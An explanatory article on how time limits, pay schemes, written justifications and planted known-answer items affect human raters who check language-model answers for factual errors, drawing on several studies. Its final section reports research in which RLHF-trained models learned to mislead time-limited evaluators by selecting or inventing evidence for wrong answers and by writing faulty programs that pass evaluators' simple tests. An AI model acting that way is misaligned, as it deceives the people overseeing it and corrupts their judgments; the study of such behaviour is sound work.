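# Time limits, accuracy pay and written justifications for human raters who check model answers for factual errors

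## What a factuality rater does and how missed errors are counted

Large language models sometimes make false statements, so companies and researchers hire people to check their answers. A rater (or annotator) takes one statement from an answer, usually looks it up on the web, and records whether it is true. This verdict is a factuality rating. When researchers treat a verdict as correct and score other people or programs against it, they call it a gold label.

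Human raters are slow and expensive, so many evaluations replace them with an automatic judge, a program that is usually itself a language model. Developers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with gold labels from people. If the people missed an error, the false statement is labeled true, and a judge that catches the error is scored as wrong.

Whoever commissions the checking decides how much time raters get per item, whether to pay them for accuracy or for volume, and whether each verdict needs a written justification. These choices may change how many errors raters catch.

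### One rating, step by step

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives a typical example of a rater's work. A user asks why some lakes are green. The answer explains that algae spread mainly because of abundant nutrients, particularly phosphorus and nitrogen, and adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater has to judge that last sentence.

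The rater begins by reading the whole answer, because "these elements" could mean anything when the sentence is read alone. The rater then splits the sentence into two claims, one about phosphorus and one about nitrogen, searches for each, and decides which results to trust. An environmental agency's page on algal blooms should count for more than an anonymous post. Finally, the rater judges the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is accurate. Raters in this study could choose "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed", or say that the sentence needed no assessment or that they could not confidently assess it.

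The gold label for the algae sentence is "Accurate", and few raters would struggle with it. Harder sentences contain a name, a date and a quantity, any of which may be wrong. Jain and colleagues told raters that a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, so a rater who stops searching before finding the contradicting evidence can mark a false claim as accurate while still following the instructions.

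In other projects, raters don't search for evidence themselves. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators saw up to ten search results with each claim and had to judge it from those alone, without using their own knowledge. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it. Even with the same evidence, two annotators chose the same label for only 78% of 261 claims.

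Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, gave three professional annotators up to ten web pages per claim from a list of vetted sites and asked them to record the link and passage behind each judgment. For example, the annotators refuted a model's claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money by citing a page stating that users pay nothing. Of the 1,913 claims, 29% ended with neither support nor contradiction, although only two had no page to inspect. Designs of this kind cannot show what happens when a rater gives up a search too soon. The Google DeepMind study is more useful for that question.

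### The set-up of the Google DeepMind study

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then named Bard) gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters from a pool with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and thought them very accurate, but gave no figure. If only one of the three raters finds an error, the sentence is still labeled true in the gold set.

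The raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Participants took a short tutorial, passed a comprehension quiz, and spent the rest of the hour rating. The researchers paid them by the hour and told them to put quality before quantity. In the first round, 475 people worked without AI help and averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, or a little under two and a half minutes per sentence. To control for differences in speed, the researchers analyzed only the first 28 ratings from each person, which left about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

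The team also built an AI fact-checker, ran it 50 times on each sentence, and measured its confidence by how much the valid runs agreed. The second round covered only the 611 sentences with confidence of 75% or less, and its main results are for the 280 with 62% or less. Some participants in that round saw parts of the program's output, and separate groups could earn a bonus for accuracy. In a third round, raters with more practice checked all 1,918 sentences again. Because the 280 sentences are harder for both people and the program, results for them are not comparable with results for the full set.

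For scoring, the researchers merged "Unsupported" and "Disputed" into "Inaccurate". They counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer whatever the item's gold label.

### Counting missed errors

Three measures describe how well a rater does. The detection rate is the share of false statements that the rater marks as false. The false alarm rate is the share of true statements that the rater marks as false. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The table below shows three invented raters who each check the same 100 statements, 20 of which are false.

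| | Rater A | Rater B, who marks everything true | Rater C, who says "false" more readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentences marked false (of 20) | 14 | 0 | 17 |
| True sentences marked false (of 80) | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 0% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 87% |

Rater B does no work at all and scores 80%. Rater C catches three more errors than Rater A and has the lower accuracy. The reason is that true sentences outnumber false ones. If *p* is the share of false sentences, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

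accuracy = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

With *p* at 20%, raising the detection rate by ten points adds only two points of accuracy, and a rise of 2.5 points in the false alarm rate cancels that gain. A change to the working conditions could therefore help raters catch many more errors while hardly changing their accuracy.

The invented share of 20% is close to the 21% that Niwa and colleagues found to be false among claims on which they reached a clear verdict. Their questions came from misleading information on Japanese social media, and several of the eleven models they tested are now old, so current models may well make fewer errors on ordinary questions. When errors are rarer, accuracy is a weaker measure of how well a rater detects them.

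Jain and colleagues report accuracy but neither a detection rate nor the share of sentences that were false. Individual raters in the first round were right 75.1% of the time. If a fifth of the sentences were false, someone who marked every sentence "Accurate" would have been right 80% of the time. The share may have been higher, but without it we can't work out how many errors the raters missed. A project that wants to measure its own raters' detection rates has to know which items are false. It usually does this by hiding known-answer items, whose correct verdict someone has already established, among the ordinary ones.

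### Scoring automatic judges against human labels

The same measures apply to language models used as judges. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator labelled 101 claims and found 46 unsupported. Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 and GPT-5.2 missed one, so their detection rates were 100% and 98%. Each model wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims.

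These scores are excellent, but they cover only the errors that one annotator noticed. In the other annotator's separate sample, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator had accepted. The paper attributes this to the model applying a stricter standard to borderline overstatements. That may be right, but the comparison would have given the same result if the annotator had overlooked the overstatements.

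Suppose a judge that never makes a mistake rates the 100 sentences in the table above, and Rater A's verdicts serve as the gold labels. The judge scores 90%, because the six errors that Rater A missed count as false alarms by the judge, and Rater A's four false alarms count as errors that the judge missed.

Judges make mistakes in both directions, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, annotators agreed with 97% of the "supported" labels from the automatic checker VeriScore, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. Niwa and colleagues found that one model labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw each claim with the passage that decided the matter. The figure rose to 93% when they added the original question and the full answer, along with an instruction to judge only the claim. Identifying this as a fault required good labels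 for the false claims.

More projects now depend on such comparisons. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, surveyed papers on long model-written text at the main computational linguistics conferences. At one of these, EMNLP, the share of papers in which people and a language model rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. A language model did this part of the counting, so these figures may not be exact.

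### How time, pay and justifications could act

Raters can search more when they have more time. A rater can read the top search result in thirty seconds, but needs something like five minutes to open the source and check the date in the claim against the date on the page.

Pay is more likely to improve accuracy by making raters more careful. A rater paid by volume earns more by accepting the first plausible page and moving on. Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to read that page properly, or to look for another if they still have doubts.

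A written justification could do some of both. A rater who must supply a link has to find a page first, and copying out the relevant passage may help the rater notice where it differs from the claim.

But each of these choices could also change how readily a rater says "false", even if the rater learns nothing more about the sentence. Someone who expects a bonus for catching errors may flag whatever looks doubtful. A justification rule could have the opposite effect. If only a "false" verdict needs a source, a rater who suspects an error but cannot document it will probably answer "true".

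The false alarm rate helps to tell these effects apart. Better searching and greater care should raise detection while false alarms hold steady or fall. Greater readiness to say "false" raises both. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, offers a single number for the ability to separate true from false:

*d′* = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Rater A has a *d′* of 0.524 + 1.645, or 2.17. For Rater C it is 1.036 + 1.150, or 2.19. The two are almost equally good at the task, and nearly all of Rater C's extra detection comes from a lower threshold for saying "false". The formula assumes that a rater's impressions of true and false statements each follow a bell curve with the same spread. That fits web search only loosely, since a rater often either finds the contradicting page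 or does not. Still, reporting detection and false alarms together costs nothing extra once the correct verdicts exist.

How often do projects use one arrangement or another? The published record gives a poor answer. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and noted which details of the human evaluation each one reported:

- 29% mentioned pay
- 35% named the platform that supplied the annotators
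- 14% stated any rule about who could take part
- 71% gave some information about the annotators' background, most often their education
- 22% described a procedure for ensuring quality, such as training or a pilot.

The survey gave papers credit for any mention of a criterion, so a paper could get credit for pay without giving the amount or saying whether annotators were paid by the hour or by the item. None of the survey's 20 criteria covers time per item or written justifications, so it cannot show how common either is. The survey also covers dialogue, summaries and stories as well as factual answers. Papers that used people to test automatic judges were not obviously better documented than the others.

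*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a broader audit, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers report annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%. Many evidently call their annotators experts, students or crowdworkers without describing them further. Only 34.1% of tasks came with guidelines complete enough for someone else to repeat the work. Studies that evaluate model output omit pay, training and quality control more often than studies that build datasets. This audit does not score time per item either.

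The few papers that report how fast raters work give very different rates. Raters in the first round of the Google DeepMind study checked about 25 sentences an hour. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of false claims in model output, the people who labelled a subset of the data checked roughly 350 claims an hour. A claim is often shorter than a sentence, but about ten seconds per claim is hardly enough time to run a search and read a result.

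## Planting known errors to test raters

Measuring how many errors raters miss requires items with known answers, because rating speed does not show this. Project staff can make such items by putting errors into some true sentences. They then hide these among the ordinary work and count how many errors the raters find. Repeating the count under different time limits or pay rules shows whether a change helps.

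### Making the items

A project can make its items in five steps:

1. Take sentences from real model answers of the kind the raters will check.
2. Compare each sentence with a reliable source and keep only the true ones.
3. Leave some as they are. In each of the others, change one thing, such as a date, a name or a quantity, and confirm that the new version is false.
4. Hide both kinds among the ordinary items, in the same format.
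5. Work out the detection rate from the altered sentences and the false alarm rate from the unaltered ones.

A sentence needs to be checked before someone plants an error in it, because changing a false sentence can make it true. Suppose a model writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934, and someone changes the date to 1932 without looking it up. The bridge did open in 1932, so every rater who correctly accepts the altered sentence loses a mark.

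Planting only one error per sentence keeps the score easy to interpret. If a sentence contains three errors, a rater with a 50% chance of finding each one has an 88% chance of finding at least one. The planted error also has to fit the rest of the answer. If the correct date appears again two paragraphs later, a rater can catch the error without searching for anything.

### DeepFact's test of specialists

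*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used hidden items to test specialists who were checking "deep research reports" in their own fields. These reports are long literature surveys that an AI system writes after searching the web. The specialists were PhD students with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in the area. Each wrote six research questions, received reports from three AI systems, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has fifteen reports, which implies five specialists. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The researchers sampled about 40 sentences per report, favoring those that mattered most to the report's argument and those that an automatic checker had doubted.

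Hidden items made up a quarter of each batch, and the researchers planned to include one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. They wrote the unsupported claims by altering real sentences to imitate mistakes they had seen models make in a pilot. One alteration swapped the names of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each was credited with the other's finding. Another changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. A third changed persistence from one of the factors behind better listening scores in a study of language learners to the primary factor. The researchers checked by hand that every change had introduced an error.

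For the supported items, the researchers chose sentences that cited a source and made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that the source backed each sentence, and then a person confirmed it. About a month after the rating ended, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden items, explained how they had made them, and asked whether the verdicts were right. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts. This makes gross mistakes in the items unlikely, although it is much easier to agree that a sentence is false once someone has pointed out the error.

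Working without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden items correctly. Of the 143, 120 had been altered and 23 were supported claims, so marking every item "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The specialists caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%) if they accepted all 23 supported claims, and 87 (73%) if they wrongly rejected all 23. The true detection rate is probably nearer 53%, because the supported claims were narrow and came with a citation.

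The specialists don't seem to have been rushing. They knew that full payment, which averaged about $30 an hour, depended on passing a hidden check. The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. An older study of computer code, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), had a similar outcome. Contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task looking for bugs that other people had inserted, yet caught far fewer than language models did. Some of the contractors lacked the knowledge the task required.

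### What the later rounds changed

The specialists then went through three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent checked the same claims and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist decided whether that evidence was better than the existing reasons for the label. The researchers told the specialists that both sides could be wrong and did not say how good the agents were.

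| Round | AI agent | Hidden items right | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the first audit, the improvement came entirely from items the agent got right. The specialists had 56 hidden items wrong. The agent was right about 40 of these, and the specialists corrected 32. The agent was also wrong about the other 16, and the specialists corrected none. The procedure reopens a label only when the agent disputes it, so nobody had a reason to look at those 16 again. The agent also introduced some errors. On four of the 23 items that only the specialist had right, the specialist switched to the agent's wrong answer.

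The rise from 61% to 91% can't be attributed to extra time alone. The specialists spent longer on the claims, but they also saw another party's verdict and evidence, and no comparison group rechecked the claims without seeing these. The score could also have risen because specialists became readier to say "unsupported", the correct answer for 84% of the hidden items. The first audit's 80.4% is still below the 84% a person would get by answering "unsupported" every time.

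### How ordinary annotators did

Research reports are unusually hard to check. Findeis, Weers and colleagues planted errors in much shorter answers for *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts, with each answer roughly five or eight sentences long. In one answer of each pair, they inserted one to three errors by hand, usually wrong numbers, names or dates, and tried to keep the style the same. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer. For example, one answer blames the Leaning Tower of Pisa's lean on its unstable foundation "and possibly sabotage", which is presumably an inserted error.

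Three non-expert annotators said which answer in each pair was better. They called 18% of the comparisons ties. In the rest, they preferred the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time; guessing would have given 50%. Across all comparisons, they chose correctly about 63% of the time and preferred the answer with planted errors 19% of the time.

These figures measure which answer annotators preferred, not whether they detected the error. An annotator can notice a wrong date and still prefer that answer because it reads better. The researchers also removed only the model's obvious mistakes from the "correct" answers, so others may have remained, and an annotator who spotted one could be marked wrong. Findeis and colleagues thought it plausible that time limits and tiredness had hurt the annotators' performance, but they did not test this.

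### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors are useful for testing raters because the person who made the change knows exactly where the error is. If a test uses errors that models made by themselves, somebody has to find them first, and experts often disagree about where they are. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists looked for the first wrong step in model-written physics solutions that contained only natural mistakes. When two annotators both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time.

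But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. The best comparison comes from software that checks answers drawn from databases. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks that relied on a language model stopped 70–90% of the planted errors they were meant to catch, while the full system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. The 70–90% figure also overstates how well the checks detect errors, because the system stopped a third or more of the unaltered answers too. Human raters may not show the same gap, and a clever person could plant errors that are harder to catch than real ones. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that raters catch natural errors at the same rate as planted ones.

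The difference matters most when a project uses its detection rate to estimate how many errors remain in its gold labels. If raters mark a share *q* of the ordinary sentences as false, the share that really is false is

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*),

where *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Say raters flag 180 of 1,000 sentences and have a false alarm rate of 5%. With a detection rate of 70%, about 200 sentences are false and the raters missed 60. If they catch 70% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, about 289 are false and they missed 144.

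The gap is less of a problem when comparing two working conditions, provided that the planted errors are of the same kinds as the real ones. A wrong date may take a single search to expose, while a missing qualification can require reading a whole paper. A project that plants only wrong dates will therefore underestimate how long raters can usefully spend on an answer. Copying the mistakes models really make, as Huang and colleagues did, reduces this risk. So does adding a smaller set of natural errors that experts have confirmed without time pressure.

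### How many errors to plant

A detection rate measured on a sample is uncertain. For *n* planted errors, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(*D*(1 − *D*) / *n*)

either side of the measured rate. At a detection rate of 70%, 50 planted errors give an interval of about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be anything from 57% to 83%. With 200 the interval is about 6 points either way. Comparing two conditions takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 80%, a project needs about 290 ratings of planted errors under each condition.

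The formula assumes that every rating is independent, so the interval is too narrow when a few people supply all the ratings. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of planted errors per rater and *r* is the correlation between ratings by the same person. If ten raters see twenty errors each and *r* is 0.1, the 200 ratings carry as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval widens to 11 points either way. Claims from the same report are also correlated, so Huang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole reports. They put the gain from the second audit to the third at between 1.4 and 7.9 points.

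Judging individual raters is harder still. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), three annotators each judged a set of arguments that included eight planted fallacies, and caught seven, seven and six. For a rater who catches seven out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 47% to almost 100%. Eight items are enough to identify someone who isn't reading, but too few to distinguish a good rater from a mediocre one.

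One rule of thumb sets the number of known-answer items per rater at the square root of the number of labels the rater will give. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) traces it to research on estimation tasks, such as guessing the price of a product. A rater who gives 400 labels would get 20 known-answer items. Even if all 20 contain errors, the interval around the rater's detection rate is 20 points either way. The specialists in *DeepFact* had about 29 hidden items each, 24 of them altered. Spreading the errors over many raters and comparing the pooled results of each condition makes more sense.

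The test also needs enough unaltered items. With only 23, a false alarm rate of 10% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, which is too imprecise to show whether raters have become better at finding errors or just more suspicious.

### Keeping raters from recognizing the items

Raters who recognize a test item may check it more carefully than their other work. This happens most often when items from a small pool are reused, because raters notice the repeats and flag them. A project can avoid this by making a large pool and showing each rater an item only once. It should also avoid showing the same rater both the original and the altered version of a sentence.

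Small differences in format can reveal that an error was planted. In two of the three alterations that Huang and colleagues print in full, the new sentence lacks the original's web link. If the specialists saw the sentences in that form, the missing link may have made them suspicious or made the claim harder to check.

Planting errors also makes raters encounter errors more often. In the *DeepFact* test, 27% of the unaltered claims were unsupported, and adding the 120 altered claims raised the share to about 41%. Raters who keep finding errors may come to expect them and mark claims "false" more readily, so a project measuring normal behavior should plant errors sparingly and run the test for longer.

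Huang and colleagues told raters that hidden items existed. This is fairer to people whose pay depends on those items, but it probably makes everyone more careful than usual. Readers can judge such effects only if the project describes its test. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends reporting how the project selected its known-answer items, how often they appeared and what score a worker needed to stay.

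### When the reference answers are wrong

The main objection to scoring raters at all is that the reference answers also come from people with limited time. Jain and colleagues took the majority label of three trained raters as correct. If each of three raters independently catches 70% of errors, the majority catches 78%, which leaves more than a fifth of the false sentences labeled true. Trained raters may well do better than 70%, but people who use the same search engine tend to find the same pages and miss the same errors, which makes a majority vote less helpful.

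Huang and colleagues found signs of such mistakes in older datasets. They ran their automatic checker on three of them and had people re-examine the cases where it disagreed with the human label:

- On ExpertQA, the checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts rechecked 30 of these without seeing either verdict, and sided with the checker 28 times.
- On Factcheck-Bench, it disagreed with 36 of 200. The researchers themselves judged that 32 of these probably reflected faults in the labels or the claims.
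- On SciFact, it disagreed with 29 of 188. In 12 cases the dataset's own evidence did not support its label. Experts could settle ten of the rest, and favored the checker in four.

One Factcheck-Bench claim was that Lawson, a chain of shops, "was first established in 1975". The label was "true", and 1975 is the right year for the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. A rater who stopped at the first search result could easily have missed this. Nobody knows how long the original annotators spent, so these cases don't prove that haste was to blame. Re-examining only the checker's disagreements with the annotators also favors the checker, because it can turn an apparent error into a success but can't reveal a label that both got wrong.

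A slower second pass over the labels should therefore include some that nobody has disputed, but it need not cover everything. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round, the final score was 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for auditing all of them and 76.2% for auditing a quarter.

Adjudication, in which another person settles disagreements, works best when that person doesn't know which labels are in dispute. For *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how false information affects language models, the adjudicator received twenty unmarked rows. The first annotator and an automated pass had differed on ten of them. Both human annotators had already agreed on the other ten, which served as a hidden check on the adjudicator. Adjudicators also need to know the subject. In the *DeepFact* pilot, second annotators from even slightly different specialties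 often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Most of the objection does not apply to planted errors. A person who changes 1932 to 1934 has to compare one sentence with one source, while a rater has to search for an error that may not be there, so limited time hinders the person planting the error much less. The objection applies more to unaltered items, which are presumed correct only until someone finds an error in them. If several raters independently flag the same unaltered item, the project should check it again before recording their verdicts as false alarms.

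## Giving raters more time per item

People who rate answers for Google have described time limits ranging from 3 to 30 minutes per task. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that raters employed by GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies people to judge answers from Google's AI products, at first had 30 minutes per task. The limit later fell to 15 minutes, and for some raters to 10. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters and that the ratings do not directly affect its models.

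The older three-minute figure comes from Alba (2023), *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, a Bloomberg article based on interviews with contract workers and documents they shared. The documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Six workers said their tasks had become more numerous and complex over the previous year. They had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without special expertise. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the contractor Appen, said an automated system flagged people who took their time.

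Google disputed the claim about automatic flagging and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It also said that its suppliers set pay, hours and tasks, and that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg. Accenture, another supplier, said it does not comment on client work.

The raters' instructions partly support Google's point. To judge whether an answer was helpful, raters were to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, with no need for a rigorous fact check. One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor mistake. Three minutes may be enough for a rating of that kind. But such ratings are unsuitable as gold labels for factual accuracy, because the instructions allowed raters to overlook errors.

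A union survey suggests that complaints about time are common among American data workers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, released by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), draws on a survey of 160 people and interviews with 15. More than half of the workers who receive an "average estimated time" for each task said that it is often too short to complete the task accurately. The survey did not measure errors, and it covered many kinds of data work besides fact-checking. Unions campaign for better conditions, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to respond.

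In the same survey, 87% said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. A longer time limit would do little to help a rater who doesn't know how to tell whether a source is reliable.

### The slower third round at Google DeepMind

In the Google DeepMind study of Gemini's answers, unaided raters were right more often in the third round than in the first, and the average pace was about half as fast. This looks like a large benefit from extra time, though it may not be one.

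| | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per paid hour | 25.2 | 13.0 |
| Minutes per rating | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Accuracy of individual unaided raters | 75.1% | 82.7% |

But Jain and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of time and did not tell anyone to slow down in the third round. The raters came from the same pool as before, and many had practised on the earlier rounds or on other teams' factuality tasks. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to this experience. People who found the work difficult may also have been less likely to come back, which would raise the average even if nobody improved.

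The two paces also come from different groups. Everyone in the first round worked without AI help, while the third-round pace of 13.0 ratings an hour is an average over four groups, three of which saw output from the AI fact-checker. In the second round, every form of AI help had slowed raters because it gave them more to read. The unaided raters in the third round, whose accuracy was 82.7%, therefore probably worked faster than 13 ratings an hour, but Jain and colleagues do not report that group's pace separately.

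A comparison of the second and third rounds also suggests that practice improved accuracy. On the 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time in the second round and 74.1% in the third. The average pace fell only slightly between these rounds, from 14.2 to 13.0 ratings an hour. However, the second round covered only harder sentences, which probably take longer, so raters may have slowed down more on sentences of equal difficulty than these averages suggest.

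The second round also shows that raters can spend longer on a sentence without getting much more accurate. The group that saw the AI's search results, but no quotations selected from them, took the longest per sentence. Its accuracy was 68.7%, against 67.3% for the unaided group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A group that also saw quotations the AI had selected took less time and reached 73.3%. Reading the relevant passages apparently helped more than reading through a list of results.

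For a project that builds gold labels, the accuracy of the majority label matters more than the accuracy of individual raters, and it is unclear how much the majority label improved. The majority was right 85.8% of the time in the third round. For the first round, the paper gives 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, so the gain could be about five points or only one. The first round had more votes per sentence, about 5.5 compared with 3.6. If 84.7% is correct, a larger group of quick, inexperienced raters did almost as well as a smaller group of slower, practised ones.

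### Experiments that set the time

Researchers have to assign time at random to isolate its effect. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, randomly gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes for the main task. They recruited participants through Prolific, which the Google DeepMind study also used. Pay worked out at $12 an hour for both groups.

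Participants imagined that they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants received seven documents, including a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a newspaper article, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had to write an essay on whether the city should accept the offer and why. Some could consult a chatbot for all or part of the time, and others had no chatbot.

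After the essay, participants saw the titles of the documents and judged how trustworthy and relevant each one was and which side it took. They then judged eight statements about the facts in the documents, four of them right and four wrong. The results for people without a chatbot, about 50 in each group, were as follows:

| Share judged correctly | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the documents | 35.3% | 44.3% |
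| Relevance of the documents | 42.6% | 50.8% |
| Side the documents took | 32.8% | 44.4% |
| Statements about the facts | 50.0% | 57.9% |

Tripling the time raised these scores by roughly 8 to 12 points, though the exact gains are uncertain. For trustworthiness, Zhi and colleagues' standard errors imply a gain of between 2 and 16 points. It is clearer that extra time helped, because its effect was statistically significant on all four measures when the researchers combined the groups with and without a chatbot.

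Some of the gain comes from people reading more of the documents. The researchers gave no credit when someone answered "I don't know" or said they hadn't read a document, so people who ran out of time lost marks on every document they hadn't opened. A factuality rater with a short time limit has a similar problem, because they can't use a page they never open to find an error. But the experiment doesn't show how much more accurately people judged a document once they had read it.

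People also drew more valid arguments from the documents, with their essays containing an average of 3.0 after 10 minutes and 5.1 after 30. Part of this increase must come from having more time to write, but it also suggests that extra time helps when a task involves looking for evidence in several places, as fact-checking does.

With the extra time, people who could use a chatbot throughout improved on the factual statements by about nine points, slightly more than people without one. But their scores for judging trustworthiness rose only from 28.3% to 34.0%, and with 30 minutes they did significantly worse on this than people without a chatbot. Perhaps they asked the chatbot about the documents instead of considering who had written them. Raters who are allowed to use an AI assistant could do the same, and a longer time limit would then do less to improve their choice of sources.

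The task differs from factuality rating. Zhi and colleagues supplied the documents, so nobody had to search the web, and participants answered the questions after the main task. The researchers also combined right and wrong statements into a single score, so readers cannot work out a detection rate. They tested only two time limits, which is too few to show where extra time stops helping. In a pilot without a limit, people took about 20 minutes, so 30 minutes may have been more than many participants needed.

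Experiments on news headlines report results separately for true and false items. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, asked 1,635 online workers whether headlines were accurate. One group first answered quickly while holding other information in memory, then could reconsider each answer without either constraint. Another group answered once, in their own time. People believed false headlines more in their hurried answers than in their reconsidered ones, but belief in true headlines did not show the same change. Because people might change an answer just from being asked twice, it also matters that the hurried answers were worse than those of the group that answered only once.

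More time to think improved detection without a matching rise in false alarms. Sultan and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Time Pressure Reduces Misinformation Discrimination Ability but Does Not Alter Response Bias*, where participants judged true and false headlines with or without time pressure. Time pressure made people worse at telling true from false (a lower *d′*) but no more or less inclined to call a headline true.

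This is encouraging for a longer time limit, since it suggests that extra time would not simply make raters more suspicious. But people in these experiments judged headlines by what they already knew and how plausible the headlines sounded, and a few more seconds were enough to change their answers. A wrong date in a model's answer often sounds plausible, so a rater has to look it up to catch the error. The headline experiments didn't measure how many minutes that takes.

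### Persuasive answers and misleading searches

The time that raters need also depends on how convincing the wrong answers are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) capped raters' time at three minutes and tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more accurate or merely more convincing. In RLHF, a common way of training language models, people judge a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the model to produce answers that this program scores highly.

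The 35 evaluators, recruited through the freelance website Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the one it had chosen. The evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one in full at 240 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so evaluators had to find the relevant part quickly or trust the model's account of it.

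The researchers trained two versions of the model. For one, the scoring program had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of task. For the other, it had learned from the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. Wen and colleagues report how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, and the detection rate is 100% minus that figure.

| | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
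|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgments of this task | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Trained on general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The evaluators missed many more errors after the training, although the model's answers were hardly more accurate than before. In the task-specific version, they were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained models had learned to pick passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, or to invent such evidence, and to build consistent arguments on it. Raters can catch invented quotations by checking every quotation against the passage, but this takes time.

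Wen and colleagues did not vary the cap, so their results can't show how many of these errors a longer cap would have prevented. More time might have helped, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. However, these people did not have to resist a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

Results were less encouraging in a second experiment, in which ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each model-written program and could run it on their own test cases. Their share of wrong verdicts still rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained. In a pilot, the students had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The researchers had rewarded the model when its programs passed two simple tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that also passed the students'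 tests. More time would have helped only if the students had used it to write harder tests.

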